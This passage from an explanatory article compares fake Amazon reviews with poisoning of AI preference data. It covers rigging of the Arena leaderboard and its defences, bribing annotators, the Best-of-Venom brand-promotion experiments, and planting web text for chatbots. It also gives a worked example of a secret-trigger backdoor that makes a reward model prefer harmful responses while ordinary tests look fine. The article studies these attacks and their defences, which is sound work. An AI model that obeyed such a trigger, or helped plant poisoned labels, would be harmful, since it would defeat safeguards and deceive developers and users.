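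The top model's lead can be very narrow. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) tested how many votes had to be removed to change the top model. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, removing two of 57,477 votes was enough. In both, the leading model had lost to one ranked below 40th, which seemed an unusual choice by the voter. The researchers picked these two votes by calculating which ones mattered most, so the result shows how narrow the lead was, not how easily an attacker could overturn it.

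The researchers found one much sturdier benchmark, MT-bench, where they had to remove 92 of 3,355 judgements, or 2.7%. MT-bench uses 80 carefully written questions and expert annotators instead of the public, which makes it closer to paid labelling. The researchers credit those design choices for the difference, though they didn't test each one separately.

### Choosing the prompt instead of the model

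Fleisig and colleagues also describe strategic prompting, an attack that requires neither false votes nor knowledge of which models are responding. If a model is unusually good at Hungarian, an attacker can write all their prompts in Hungarian and vote honestly. The model will win more often than it would on a typical mix of prompts, and its overall rank will rise.

They tested this on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. For each model, they found the language in which it ranked highest, then added up to 10,000 more comparisons in that language. The largest gain was 15 places, which one model made on Hungarian prompts (33rd to 18th) and another on Croatian prompts (38th to 23rd). Some models moved after only 500 extra prompts. When the team divided prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematical content instead of language, models rose by up to 14 places.

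These gains might be somewhat smaller on real new prompts. The extra comparisons were copies of existing ones, so the model was certain to do as well on the new Hungarian prompts as on the old ones. The team also accepted any language with at least 20 comparisons, and a model could do well on that few partly by luck.

The number of manipulated votes or prompts needed also grows roughly in proportion to the size of the board. Arena's main text board has more than 5 million votes, about 50 times as many as the test data. If the same proportion held, an effect that took 500 prompts in the test would take about 25,000 on the main board. Some of Arena's smaller boards, such as those for code and search, have about as many votes as the test data.

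Strategic prompting is the Arena equivalent of an annotator writing 1,000 prompts about one medicine, except that the votes are honest, so checking for false votes would not catch it. The suggested defence is to sort prompts into groups, such as languages, and give each group a fixed weight in the ranking, so that additional Hungarian prompts no longer make Hungarian count for more. Choosing the groups is difficult because an attacker can pick a category that the site's operators haven't thought of.

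### Making the attack more expensive

Arena already had some defences before the Google-led team contacted its developers in August 2024, including bot detection and limits on how much a user could do. It was adding logins and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, when the team published its results in January 2025. The team sums up the price of an attack as

⌈N/m⌉ × c(account) + N × c(action) + c(detector)

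N is the number of actions the attacker needs, m is the number the site allows per account, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole account. The three costs are those of one account, one action and the classifier. If the site allowed 100 prompts per account, 45,000 prompts would require 450 accounts. If it also ignored repeated prompts, the attacker would need a new prompt and a new classifier each time. At about $2.20 per prompt, the total would be about $99,000, compared with $440 for the undefended site. This defence would not work if the model had a hidden watermark, a pattern in its wording that an attacker could detect whatever the prompt.

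Arena can also look for unusual voting. Most users have broadly similar preferences, so someone who votes for one model far more often than expected stands out. An attacker can hide by following the public ranking in every comparison that doesn't include the target model. The Google-led team proposed publishing slightly incorrect scores so that anyone who copied them could be detected. Larger errors make copying easier to detect, but they also make the leaderboard less useful to everyone else.

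Min and colleagues found other ways around the defences. Suspending users who always abstained or called a tie when the target was absent removed about 80% of the gain from one simple attack. But a strategic attacker who cast ordinary votes about 20% of the time cut the chance of detection to 20% and lost less than 15% of the attack's effect. Discarding votes that contradicted the models' past results, even with the strictest filter, only reduced the gain from about ten places to six or seven.

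None of these defences stops an attacker who pays real people. The Google-led team says it would be almost impossible to stop a well-funded attacker who hired many users to cast ordinary-looking votes. The Facebook groups where Amazon sellers find reviewers show that such people are not hard to recruit.

### Has anyone rigged the Arena?

In January 2025, Arena said it was not aware of any attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. All of the attacks described above took place in simulations. Fleisig and colleagues said in November 2026 that, for ethical reasons, they had not tried theirs on live rankings.

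A better-known complaint concerns model developers rather than voters. Fleisig and colleagues cite researchers who argue that private testing on Arena before release gave some companies an unfair advantage. A company could gain this advantage by testing several versions and publishing the best result, without rigging any votes. Arena replied that it would make clear in its rules that all developers may test several versions before release, within the limits of its system.

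The incentive to rig votes may be growing because people can now bet on the result. *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, a blog post by Castle, which sells bot detection and so has an interest in the subject, describes a Polymarket bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. The bet will pay out based on which company's model leads Arena's text ranking at noon Eastern Time on 31 December. The attacker could be a gambler with no connection to any AI company.

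In a small, informal test, Castle found that some companies' models had recognisable habits. Google's answers to one question about betting, for example, opened with the word "Winning". Castle gives no confirmed case of a rigged Arena vote, and says the published studies don't show what it would cost to manipulate the site today.

The closest real case it describes is from June 2026, when a song briefly reached first place on Spotify's US chart and the betting site Kalshi settled a bet on the result. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth, but too late to change the payout. Nobody has publicly shown that the people behind the streams had placed bets.

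## Who would pay for false labels, and how would they know it worked?

An Amazon seller who buys a fake review can check the product page to see whether it was posted. Someone who buys false preference labels has nothing to check until the model trained on them is released, which may take months. The buyer can then profit only from what that model tells other people.

### Two bargains

Suppose a seller buys n fake reviews at a net cost of k each, and they bring in x extra sales with a profit of m on each. Let q be the chance that Amazon punishes the seller, and D the cost of the punishment. The campaign pays if

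x × m > n × k + q × D

For the $25 product that costs $15 to make, the seller earns $8 per sale (m) and pays about $19.40 per fake review (k). Ten reviews cost $194, so 25 extra sales cover them if Amazon does nothing. The seller finds out within weeks whether those sales are coming, and can then buy ten more reviews or stop with a loss of less than $200.

A fake reviewer gets a free product, such as a vacuum cleaner, while an annotator earns the same wage whatever the model learns. Supervisors may comment on the quality of the work, but they don't tell annotators how a choice between two responses changed a model. Many annotators don't know whose model it is. Dias describes a project called "Spoofy Doo", on the labelling platform Telus, that didn't name its client and paid Egyptians $50 to record videos imitating security-camera footage. She also cites an investigation that found gig workers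 in Africa had unknowingly helped the US military.

Since annotators gain nothing from a changed model, a buyer has to pay them for the risk of losing their job. Each bribe b must exceed the expected loss from getting caught, which is p × (V + L): the chance of getting caught times the future pay and any other losses at stake. Let a be the number of annotators, G the value of the changed model to the buyer, and s the chance that the change survives training and reaches the released model. With q and D now standing for the buyer's own risk of exposure and its cost, the purchase pays if

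s × G > a × b + q × D

At the expected loss of $700 per annotator from the earlier example, ten annotators cost at least $7,000. The changed model must then be worth more than $140,000 to the buyer if s is 5%, or more than $700,000 if s is 1%. These values of s are illustrations, because nobody has published an estimate for a commercial model.

The bribes could be higher or lower than this. They would be higher if workers had more to lose from dismissal, and some projects that rate ChatGPT's answers have paid as much as $50 an hour, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. They would be lower if the chance of getting caught were less than one in ten, which it may be. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays interviews from New Scientist, quotes a worker called "Alice" who says only the most careless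 people get caught using AI for their tasks. "Bob", whose job was to catch them, looked through random screenshots for chatbots open in other tabs or telltale folder names on the desktop, but someone who just picks the wrong response leaves no such traces.

### Why the buyer can't easily pay by result

An Amazon seller who buys a fake review refunds the reviewer after the review appears. A buyer who pays an annotator in advance for false labels would not find out whether the annotator had supplied them. The annotator therefore does best by keeping the money and labelling honestly, which carries no risk of dismissal.

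A screenshot of each false choice wouldn't prove to the buyer that the annotator submitted that choice, because the annotator can change the answer after taking the screenshot. Keeping screenshots also breaks Outlier's confidentiality rules, and could give the company evidence of the deal on projects where it records the screen.

Paying only if the released model changes creates other problems. The annotator has to wait months for money that may never come, because the developer's training choices matter more than anything one annotator does. With s at 5%, an annotator who wants $700 on average would need a promise of $14,000. If the buyer promises the same to ten people, each of them can label honestly and hope that the other nine lie. If the model doesn't change, the buyer can't tell whether the annotators cheated or the training wiped out their work, and nobody can take the dispute to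 court.

Buyers can avoid the trust problem by doing the labelling themselves, either by getting hired or by taking over someone else's account. The labelling company then pays them for their time, and they know which labels they submitted, but they still don't know what the model will learn from them.

### A market in false labels for spam filters

People sell labels to mislead one kind of model, the spam filter. In *Bad Job*, Yeung, Salsburg and Calandrino of the US Federal Trade Commission used software to record every job offered over 30 days in early 2020 on three small websites where employers pay strangers for tiny online tasks. Of 2,609 campaigns, 65 asked workers to mark emails as "not spam". These campaigns averaged about 270 tasks each and paid an average of 26 cents per task. Email services can learn from such clicks which messages to let through, so each click is potentially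 a false training label.

Reviews cost more on the same sites. The 231 campaigns involving reviews or ratings paid 46 cents on average, although many asked for honest opinions. The "not spam" jobs tended to disappear sooner, after about four daily checks compared with nearly 14 for all campaigns. Workers may have finished them quickly, but the researchers could not tell why a campaign ended. They also could not confirm why employers posted the "not spam" jobs, and say only that these tasks may manipulate spam filters.

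Even so, paying people to mark emails as "not spam" is the closest known parallel to a trade in false preference labels. Anyone with an email account can supply the label, and the worker doesn't have to wait for the right item because the employer sends it. The employer can then check the result by sending another email to a few test accounts and seeing whether it reaches the inbox. An annotator at a labelling company offers none of these advantages, which suggests that the lack of a market for false preference labels has more to do with access and verification than with people's honesty.

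### Promoting a product

Advertising is the most obvious commercial motive for poisoning preference labels. *Best-of-Venom* suggests that marketing teams might want a model to praise their products or criticise a competitor's, and it directly tests whether poisoned preference data could make a model do this.

The researchers picked six targets: Coca Cola, Pfizer, Shell, Planned Parenthood, Antifa and refugees. They tried to make a model's responses about each one positive, and then negative, using each of two public preference datasets. That made 24 attacks.

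To create the false data, they asked PaLM 2, a Google language model, to write replies that resembled the good ones already in the dataset but mentioned the target. If the aim was to praise Coca Cola, some of the new pairs ranked a reply praising it above one that people had rejected in the original data. Others ranked praise of Coca Cola above criticism of it. The rest ranked the originally rejected reply above the criticism, so that the reward model would learn to prefer replies that didn't mention Coca Cola to replies that criticized it.

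They added 2,000 such pairs to a dataset of 44,000 (a poison rate of 4.6%) and 3,500 to the dataset of 349,000 pairs from Reddit votes (1%). They also added the replies that mentioned the target as intended to the examples for the earlier fine-tuning step, where these replies made up as much as 5.1% of the data.

The researchers then used best-of-N, a simple form of RLHF. The language model wrote 32 responses to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the language model trained on the highest-scoring one. The researchers repeated this three times and counted an attack as successful if the share of highest-scoring responses that mentioned the target as intended kept rising and reached at least 10%.

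By that measure, 18 of the 24 attacks worked. Praise was much easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 attempts at praise, at least 95% of the test prompts got a response that praised the target. None of the 12 attempts at criticism came close to that, and five of them ended at 3% or less.

The poisoned reward models picked the better response in ordinary pairs about 72% of the time, the same as clean ones, so a developer who looked only at that score would not have noticed the poisoning. But when a response praising the target was paired with one that people had originally preferred, the poisoned models chose the praise more than 90% of the time on both datasets. A clean model did so about 30% of the time on the smaller dataset and 62% on the Reddit data. The Reddit figure is high, probably because PaLM 2 writes more polished answers than the average Reddit user.

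An advertiser shouldn't expect a 75% success rate from bribing annotators, however. The researchers wrote the poisoned responses and added them directly to the data for both training steps. An annotator who only chooses between two responses can favor one that mentions Coca Cola, but can't add the mention. The team estimated that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably need the clean language model to already mention the target in more than 5.3% of its samples. A household name might meet that threshold, but an obscure brand is unlikely to.

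The developer can also hinder the attack without knowing about it. When the researchers let a clean reward model choose among the poisoned language model's responses, it picked few that mentioned the target until most of the responses did. They therefore recommend using different sources of data for the reward model and for fine-tuning. The experiment used small models by commercial standards, with 3 billion parameters for the reward model and 11 billion for the language model.

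The strongest attacks would be of little use to an advertiser, because users and the developer would notice within hours if a chatbot praised Coca Cola in 95% of its answers, whatever the question. The researchers suggest that an attacker could aim for mentions only in response to certain prompts, but they didn't test this. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that a later set of tests, called PoisonBench, also measured how well poisoned preferences could insert a brand or a political figure into a model's answers. These experiments are not evidence that a real company has tried this.

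### Rivals, states and criminals

A company might also want a model to speak badly of a competitor. Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?* quotes agency heads who warn that rivals could plant hostile reviews and forum posts for chatbots to pick up. One says competitors "can't really de-rank you in ChatGPT" but can damage a reputation. These agencies sell protection against such attacks, and their warnings are hypothetical. False labels would be a poor tool for this, because the attempts at criticism in *Best-of-Venom* often failed. The buyer would also share the benefit with the target's other competitors, as with one-star reviews on Amazon.

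A buyer of false labels could be an AI developer that wants a competitor's model to get worse. Secrecy around labelling makes this risky, because the buyer may not know which developer will receive the labels. Dias reports that Appen has worked for all five of the large technology companies in one investigation, though Google has since ended its contract. If Microsoft paid Appen annotators to label badly, it might damage its own models.

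A state or a criminal group might want a backdoor that switches off a model's safeguards. In the inequality, G could be very large for a government, and the expected loss from exposure could be small if its agents work from a country that won't extradite them. A government can also tell its own staff to apply for labelling jobs, so it doesn't have to trust a bribed stranger. Criminals have less reason to plant a backdoor, because they can download an open model and remove its safeguards.

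There is very little evidence that anyone has tried to plant a backdoor through annotators. Researchers who study these attacks generally assume that the attacker already has access to the annotators. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a paper on poisoning the preference data of image generators, states this assumption more openly than most, calling such access "a stated premise of our threat model, not a verifiable fact."

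### Conviction and protest

Some people might give false labels without being paid for them. If u is the value that an annotator places on lying, whether out of political conviction or anger, it is worth the risk when

u > p × (V + L)

A labeler who falsifies labels for personal reasons needs no bribe and has no buyer who must verify delivery. If the satisfaction comes from the act itself, the chance that the effect survives training doesn't affect the labeler's decision either.

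Annotators do come across political material. Dias found Brazilians working for Meta through Appen who checked posts and advertisements about politics and the country's floods. They received about 10 cents a post and were supposed to judge 40 an hour. Under that pressure, many asked ChatGPT for the answer. Dias reports haste and poor training, but no deliberate political slant.

One contractor has described giving false labels in protest. The contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies, told Cox of feeling guilty about the job at first. The contractor now either ignores the responses and chooses at random or deliberately picks the worst one, but doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating responses too. International Business Times quotes the contractor as saying that "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse".

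That is one anonymous person's account, and nobody has checked the labels. It is believable, though, partly because this kind of sabotage takes less effort than doing the job properly. The doubt also seems justified. Suppose an annotator who tries picks the better response 75% of the time. Choosing at random lowers this to 50%, and always choosing the response that seems worse lowers it to 25%. If one person in a group of 300 always chooses the response that seems worse, the group's overall accuracy falls from 75% to about 74.8%.

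More protesters would have a larger effect, and some grievances are widespread. Dias reports that Google ended its contract with Appen after workers in the United States asked for a rise from $10 to $14 an hour. According to HuffPost Greece, "Alice" told New Scientist that companies wanting quality data should offer quality contracts. She admitted to using ChatGPT but not to choosing bad responses on purpose. Workers with a grievance can also go slow, use AI or leave, which either saves effort or gets them out of a job they dislike.

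Making it hard to verify that false labels were delivered does little to deter protesters, who don't need proof. But they tend to have a vague goal, such as making AI worse, and their false labels err in many different ways. Someone angry about a particular subject could do more damage on that subject with fewer labels, if the platform assigns them pairs about it.

### Checking the released model

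A buyer can get some evidence of whether the false labels worked, because anyone can question a model after its release. *Best-of-Venom* tests its attacks this way, giving the finished model test prompts and counting how often it mentions the target as intended.

Detecting a small effect takes many questions but little money. Suppose a chatbot recommended a brand in 2% of its answers before the attack and 4% afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the buyer would need to ask each version about 1,100 questions, which a program can do in an afternoon.

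It is much harder to know what caused the change, because the developer will also have used new training data, changed the training method and perhaps connected the chatbot to a different search engine. Any of these could double a brand's mentions. A backdoor with a secret trigger avoids this difficulty. If a model refuses a harmful request but complies when the request ends with a meaningless word known only to the attacker, the poisoning almost certainly worked, and a buyer can test this with a handful of questions. A buyer who gave each annotator a different trigger could even tell whose labels had worked, although each trigger would need enough false labels of its own.

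Annotators who can't write prompts have to use a trigger that already appears in them, such as questions beginning with "How". Honest users will set off the trigger too, which makes the attack easier to discover. If a test fails, the buyer doesn't learn why and has to wait for the next model before trying again, whereas an Amazon seller can reword a review the same day.

Buyers can also rehearse an attack by downloading a public preference dataset, adding or flipping labels, and training an open model on the result, as academic researchers do. This lets them discard methods that fail even under favourable conditions and estimate s before they bribe anyone.

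The estimate could be far off, because the buyer doesn't know how the target company mixes and filters its data or what training follows. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that preference labels affect a model's behaviour less directly and less predictably than numerical rewards do. A rehearsal also can't show whether the developer will use preference labels for the behaviour the buyer wants to change.

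Developers may not need outside preference labels for some skills. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) discusses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes several responses to a prompt and learns from how they compare. When a fixed rule sets the scores, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct, a bribed annotator has no labels to corrupt. This protection depends on the rule. *The Alignment Illusion* treats GRPO as a way for poisoned preferences to reach an image generator, because a reward model sets the scores there. A rule can check a sum or run a computer program, but it can't decide which hot tub a chatbot should recommend, so the answers an advertiser cares about are among those most likely to depend on human judgement.

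### Planting web text instead

The advertiser has a cheaper option than paying for false labels. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a company can change an answer by publishing text that the chatbot will find. Marketing agencies call this generative engine optimization, or GEO. Some of it is ordinary publicity, and some of it is fake reviews written for chatbots.

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) bought this service to test it. For $14, a vendor put 13 posts on five public websites, all about a research topic the team had made up. The posts were online within 28 minutes, and within an hour one AI search service had cited one of them. Its answer contained distinctive phrases that the researchers had planted in the text and that no service had produced before the purchase. Like a secret trigger, the phrases let the buyer check that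 the purchase had worked, since they could hardly have come from anywhere else. We can't tell from one purchase how often such services succeed, but $14 is a fiftieth of the $700 bribe in the earlier example, and the buyer had proof of delivery the same day.

Vendors charge for proof that the chatbots' answers have changed. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) describes a Chinese agency that starts by asking chatbots about a product category, when the client's brand doesn't appear in the answers. The agency then publishes articles, asks again, and treats the job as basically done once the chatbots mention the brand in the desired way. Agencies also repeat the questions in different wordings and adjust the articles based on the answers. The newspaper recounts an exposé in which a system used for this work wrote articles about a smart wristband that didn't exist, and some chatbots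 then recommended it.

In October 2026, Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* reported on a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real ones. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* reported that BBC reporter Thomas Germain got chatbots to present him as journalism's leading hot-dog eater. These examples show that such manipulation is possible, but not how often it would work, because people publish the attempts that worked and nobody was competing with Germain for the title.

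Liu and colleagues also ran a more systematic test, with weaker results for products. They published 27 articles on nine websites that AI search services often cite. The articles covered a made-up concept, a matter of opinion and a made-up product. Within seven days, eight of ten services had cited an article on the concept, but only three had cited one on the product. Even after a service began citing the product articles, only 4 of 85 answers repeated a planted phrase, compared with 66 of 205 for the concept. The researchers don't claim that the method can reliably change a recommendation.

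Existing information may make a model harder to manipulate. In Mint's *How businesses are manipulating ChatGPT results*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal column, University of Toronto computer scientist Nick Koudas says that a model is easier to sway on subjects it has little information about. The column also describes the methods of Evan Bailyn, who runs the marketing agency First Page Sage. To make a client's hot tub the top answer for people with sciatica, his firm might place a phrase such as "highest-rated for sciatica" on at least ten websites, typically ones owned by its other clients. When a different client wanted ChatGPT to stop associating it with China, Bailyn couldn't help, because major news outlets had already reported where the company came from.

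The customers resemble the sellers who buy fake reviews on Amazon. Beijing Youth Daily reports that the customers are often small or new brands that can't afford large advertising campaigns, and that health products and cosmetics are common because their margins are high. Bailyn's clients also include many little-known companies. A bribed annotator could do least for these businesses, since a reward model can't favour a brand that the language model never mentions.

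One drawback of planted text is that it is public, so competitors and the companies that run chatbots can find it and respond. *The Grounding Wars Are Coming* (Virji, 2026) reports that Google's spam rules cover its AI answers and that Microsoft counted more than 50 attempts by 31 companies in 60 days to influence AI assistants. An advertising official told Beijing Youth Daily that DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, ranks its sources and treats the accounts of unlicensed publishers as high-risk. That fits with the experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which DeepSeek was one of the two services that never cited the article on the made-up concept, although the researchers didn't test why.

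The effect can also wear off. A technical expert told the Beijing newspaper that an answer may be distorted one day and back to normal the next. BGR cites a study by Ahrefs, a marketing company, in which nearly 80% of the blog posts that ChatGPT cited had been updated that year. An advertiser may therefore have to keep publishing, much as Amazon sellers have to keep buying reviews to maintain a rating. A change in the model's training would last until the developer retrained or replaced the model, and would work even when the chatbot didn't search the web.

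False labels therefore have an advantage mainly for buyers who want a lasting, hidden effect, such as a backdoor. Planted material can serve some high-stakes purposes too. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested autonomous AI research agents by placing a fabricated dataset where they could find it. The dataset came with an unsupported description file and no fake publications, and the users' prompts didn't mention it. It steered the conclusions of agents based on Gemini in 62% of cases, Claude in 55% and Codex in 31%. It worked equally well for rejecting a hypothesis and for exaggerating one. Someone who wants a false scientific result could try this without bribing an annotator or waiting for a new model.

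## Why does a false label spread further than a false rating?

A fake review changes one product's average rating, while a false preference label changes the weights a reward model uses to score every response. The error can therefore affect answers on subjects the dishonest annotator never saw. Honest labels spread the same way, though, and often repair the damage.

### What one review does to an average

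Suppose a product has n reviews averaging m stars, and someone adds a review of r stars. On a plain average, the score moves by

(r − m) / (n + 1)

Products that sellers promoted in the Facebook groups averaged 4.4 stars and 183 reviews, according to Proserpio, Hollenbeck and He (2021), in *How Fake Customer Reviews Do — and Don’t — Work*. One five-star review raises such a product's average by 0.6/184, or about 0.003 stars, so a seller would need 37 of them to gain a tenth of a star. A one-star review lowers the average by nearly six times as much, because it is much further from 4.4. Neither review changes any other product's average.

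On a product that nobody has reviewed, a single five-star review sets the average at five.

### What one label does to a reward model

Commercial reward models are large neural networks, but a linear model is enough to show how a label spreads. A linear model represents each response as a list of numbers called features. One feature might be 1 if the response warns about side effects and 0 if it doesn't. To score a response, the model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results.

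Suppose an honest annotator would prefer one of two responses. Let d be the features of this better response minus those of the worse one, and let θ be the list of weights. The gap between the two scores, called the margin, is θ·d, the sum of each feature difference times its weight. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the modelled chance that the better response wins is σ(θ·d), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

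Training changes the weights in small steps, and η is the step size. An honest label changes θ by

+η(1 − σ(θ·d)) d

A flipped label, which names the worse response as the winner, changes it by

−ησ(θ·d) d

In the earlier example with an 88% chance, these steps are 0.12ηd and 0.88ηd in size. The two multipliers always add up to 1, so swapping an honest label for a false one shifts the step by exactly ηd, whatever the current weights are. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* proves this for linear reward models and a similar result for a simplified form of DPO. An attacker who knows the features can calculate in advance the shift each flipped label will cause.

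Now take any other pair, with feature difference d′. After the false label, its margin changes by

−ησ(θ·d)(d·d′)

The last factor measures how much the two pairs have in common. Suppose the model has two features, a warning about side effects and an exact dose. An annotator compares two responses about a painkiller that differ only in the warning, so d = (1, 0), and falsely labels the one without it as better. For another question in the data, about sleeping pills, the better response has both a warning and a dose and the other has neither, so d′ = (1, 1) and d·d′ = 1. If the step size is 0.1 and the model gave the painkiller response with the warning an 88% chance of being better before the false label, the margin on the sleeping pills falls by 0.088, although the annotator never saw that question.

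The false label doesn't change the model's preference between two responses about a stuck screw if they don't differ in either feature. It helps on a question about boiling an egg, where a warning about side effects would be clutter, because it lowers the model's preference for such warnings.

A false label affects more cases than a false review, but its effect on each case is no stronger. Suppose 1,000 labels concern only the warning, and 880 favour it. A fully trained model will give the response with the warning an 88% chance of winning. If one of those 880 annotators had lied and chosen the response without the warning, the chance would be 87.9%. Many labels dilute a lie just as many reviews do. But the false label lowers that chance by 0.1 points in every comparison where only the warning differs, whatever the medicine.

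Honest labels spread in the same way, so honest labels about sleeping pills can correct a false label about a painkiller. With a fake five-star review of a vacuum cleaner, only that vacuum's buyers can outvote it. An attacker who wants a lasting effect on the model has to target a feature that honest labels rarely cover.

### Why a backdoor survives honest labels

A secret trigger provides such a feature. Suppose a reward model has two features. The first is 1 if the response is safe, for example because it refuses a harmful request. The second is 1 only if the response is safe and the prompt contains the trigger. When a safe response competes with a harmful one, d is (1, 0) on an ordinary prompt and (1, 1) on a prompt with the trigger. The safe response's margin is therefore the first weight on ordinary prompts and the sum of both weights on prompts with the trigger.

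Suppose the first weight starts at 2 and the second at 0, so the safe response has an 88% chance with or without the trigger. In each round, the attacker submits one false label on a prompt with the trigger, then honest annotators submit five labels on ordinary prompts, always choosing the safe response. The table shows four rounds with a step size of 1, which is far larger than developers would use but keeps the example short.

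| Labels so far | First weight | Second weight | Safe response wins, no trigger | Safe response wins, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 0.00 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 false | 1.12 | −0.88 | 75% | 56% |
| 1 false, 5 honest | 2.02 | −0.88 | 88% | 76% |
| 2 false, 10 honest | 2.09 | −1.64 | 89% | 61% |
| 3 false, 15 honest | 2.20 | −2.25 | 90% | 49% |
| 4 false, 20 honest | 2.32 | −2.74 | 91% | 40% |

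The first false label lowers both weights by the same amount. Five honest labels restore the first weight, but they can't change the second, because the second feature is 0 in every pair the honest annotators judge. By the end, the model prefers the harmful response whenever the trigger is present. A developer who tests it on ordinary prompts will see it improve from 88% to 91%.

After the first round, the honest labels raise the chance of the safe response on triggered prompts from 56% to 76%, because those prompts share the first feature. The attacker has to keep adding false labels to bring that chance below 50%.

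The backdoor also depends on honest annotators rarely labeling prompts that contain the trigger. Under these two conditions, a fully trained model can fit the triggered prompts separately from the ordinary ones. The probability of the safe response on triggered prompts then settles at the share of labels there that chose it, so the attacker needs more than half of those labels to reverse the preference. This is easy with a secret word that only the attacker types, which is like a product nobody else has reviewed. It is much harder with questions beginning with "How", which honest annotators judge all the time. Having different people write the prompts and rank the responses also helps, because honest annotators can then end up labeling the attacker's triggered prompts.

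Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved a more general result for models that sort items into two classes, such as spam filters. Their attacker adds an invisible pixel or a special character to typical spam emails and labels them "not spam". The filter learns to let through emails with that mark and works normally on the rest. They prove that this attack succeeds if the ordinary emails leave some feature unused, the attacker supplies enough marked emails, and the filter fits its training data perfectly.

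The number of marked emails an attacker needs depends on how complex the filter is and how reliable the backdoor has to be. It doesn't depend on the number of ordinary emails, so a developer can't dilute the attack by collecting more of them. An attacker who wants to change a model's behaviour on all inputs has a harder task, because every honest label counteracts the false ones. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites an earlier theoretical analysis of this case, in which the number of false pairs the attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

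The attacker may not need to know what the ordinary data look like. Manoj and Blum prove that when a linear model has far more features than the data use, a trigger chosen at random will usually work. They measure the spare room in a model by its memorization capacity, the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs that the model could label in any way while still getting the ordinary data right. In the two-feature example, the prompts with the trigger are one such group. A model with only the first feature could not learn a separate rule for those prompts, so honest labels would fully correct the effect of the false ones.

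Some of Manoj and Blum's results favour the defender. In certain natural settings, no backdoor can succeed. In another setting, the mark is small and the developer requires the model to separate the two classes by a clear margin without using large weights. The model then can't fit all the training data, and the leftover errors reveal the attack. These errors would be a less useful warning with preference labels. Manoj and Blum assume that every item has one correct class, but honest annotators often disagree about which response is better, so a reward model has leftover errors even when nobody has lied.

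### Limits on the spread

False labels add up only if they push the weights in similar directions. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* puts a ceiling on what an attacker can achieve by flipping K labels. If a single flip shifts the training step by at most one unit, K flips shift it by at most

√(K + μK(K − 1))

μ is the greatest overlap between any two pairs in the dataset, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same direction). With 100 flips, the ceiling is 10 units if μ is 0, about 46 if μ is 0.2, and 100 if μ is 1. A hundred false labels on one subject can therefore have a much larger effect than a hundred scattered ones, such as a protester's.

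An attacker who could choose which labels to flip would look for pairs that overlap with the targeted response. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* does this in its simpler methods. To promote a response, these methods start by flipping the labels of pairs in which the losing response closely resembles it, and to demote one, they flip pairs in which the winner resembles it. They measure resemblance in several ways, such as the distance between two texts once a language model has turned them into lists of numbers.

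The researchers found the method especially effective on a dataset of comparisons about harmful answers. They suggest this is because the dataset reuses a fairly small set of prompts and responses, so the same response appears in many pairs and false labels on those pairs reinforce one another. A developer could presumably weaken this effect by collecting more varied responses, although the overlap also helps accurate labels offset honest mistakes.

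Neural networks make the spread harder to predict, for attackers as well as defenders, because they don't have a fixed list of features. The same formula holds if d stands for the difference in how the two responses' scores react to a tiny change in each weight, but that difference changes during training, so an attacker can no longer add up the contributions of the flipped labels in advance. Topics that look unrelated to a person may also overlap inside the network, so a false label about painkillers could affect answers about another subject.

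*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* says that the effect of a changed reward model on the language model also depends on the reinforcement-learning method and on the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point.

### Ratings spread through people

The rating formula doesn't account for people usually seeing a score before they add to it. If the score influences them, one false rating can skew later ratings that are sincere.

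It is hard to tell from ordinary data whether early votes influence later ones, because a comment with many early upvotes may simply be good. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor avoided this problem in *Social influence bias* (2013) by assigning early votes at random. Over five months, they gave some of 101,281 comments on a news site a single upvote, gave others a single downvote, and left the rest alone. The researchers couldn't name the site for legal reasons, but Aral told MIT News that it worked along the lines of Reddit.

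The next person to see a comment with a planted upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than a comment with no planted vote. Comments with planted upvotes had final ratings 25% higher on average. Planted downvotes also attracted more downvotes, but other users responded with upvotes that cancelled these out.

The planted upvote seems to have changed at least some users' opinions. The planted votes drew more people into voting, but the same groups of users also became more likely to vote up. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, his own summary of the study, Taylor (2013) writes that the team found little evidence that the upvote worked by attracting a different crowd, such as people who like to vote for popular things.

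The effect appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, "fun" or general news. Duncan Watts of Microsoft Research, who was not on the team, asked whether users corrected downvotes because the mood on that site was generally positive.

A later experiment on Reddit gives some support to that suspicion. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a program that picked a new post every two minutes and gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing, sometimes after a delay of up to an hour. They recorded the post's score four days later and subtracted their own vote. A second program did the same with comments, and the two covered about 93,000 posts and 96,000 comments.

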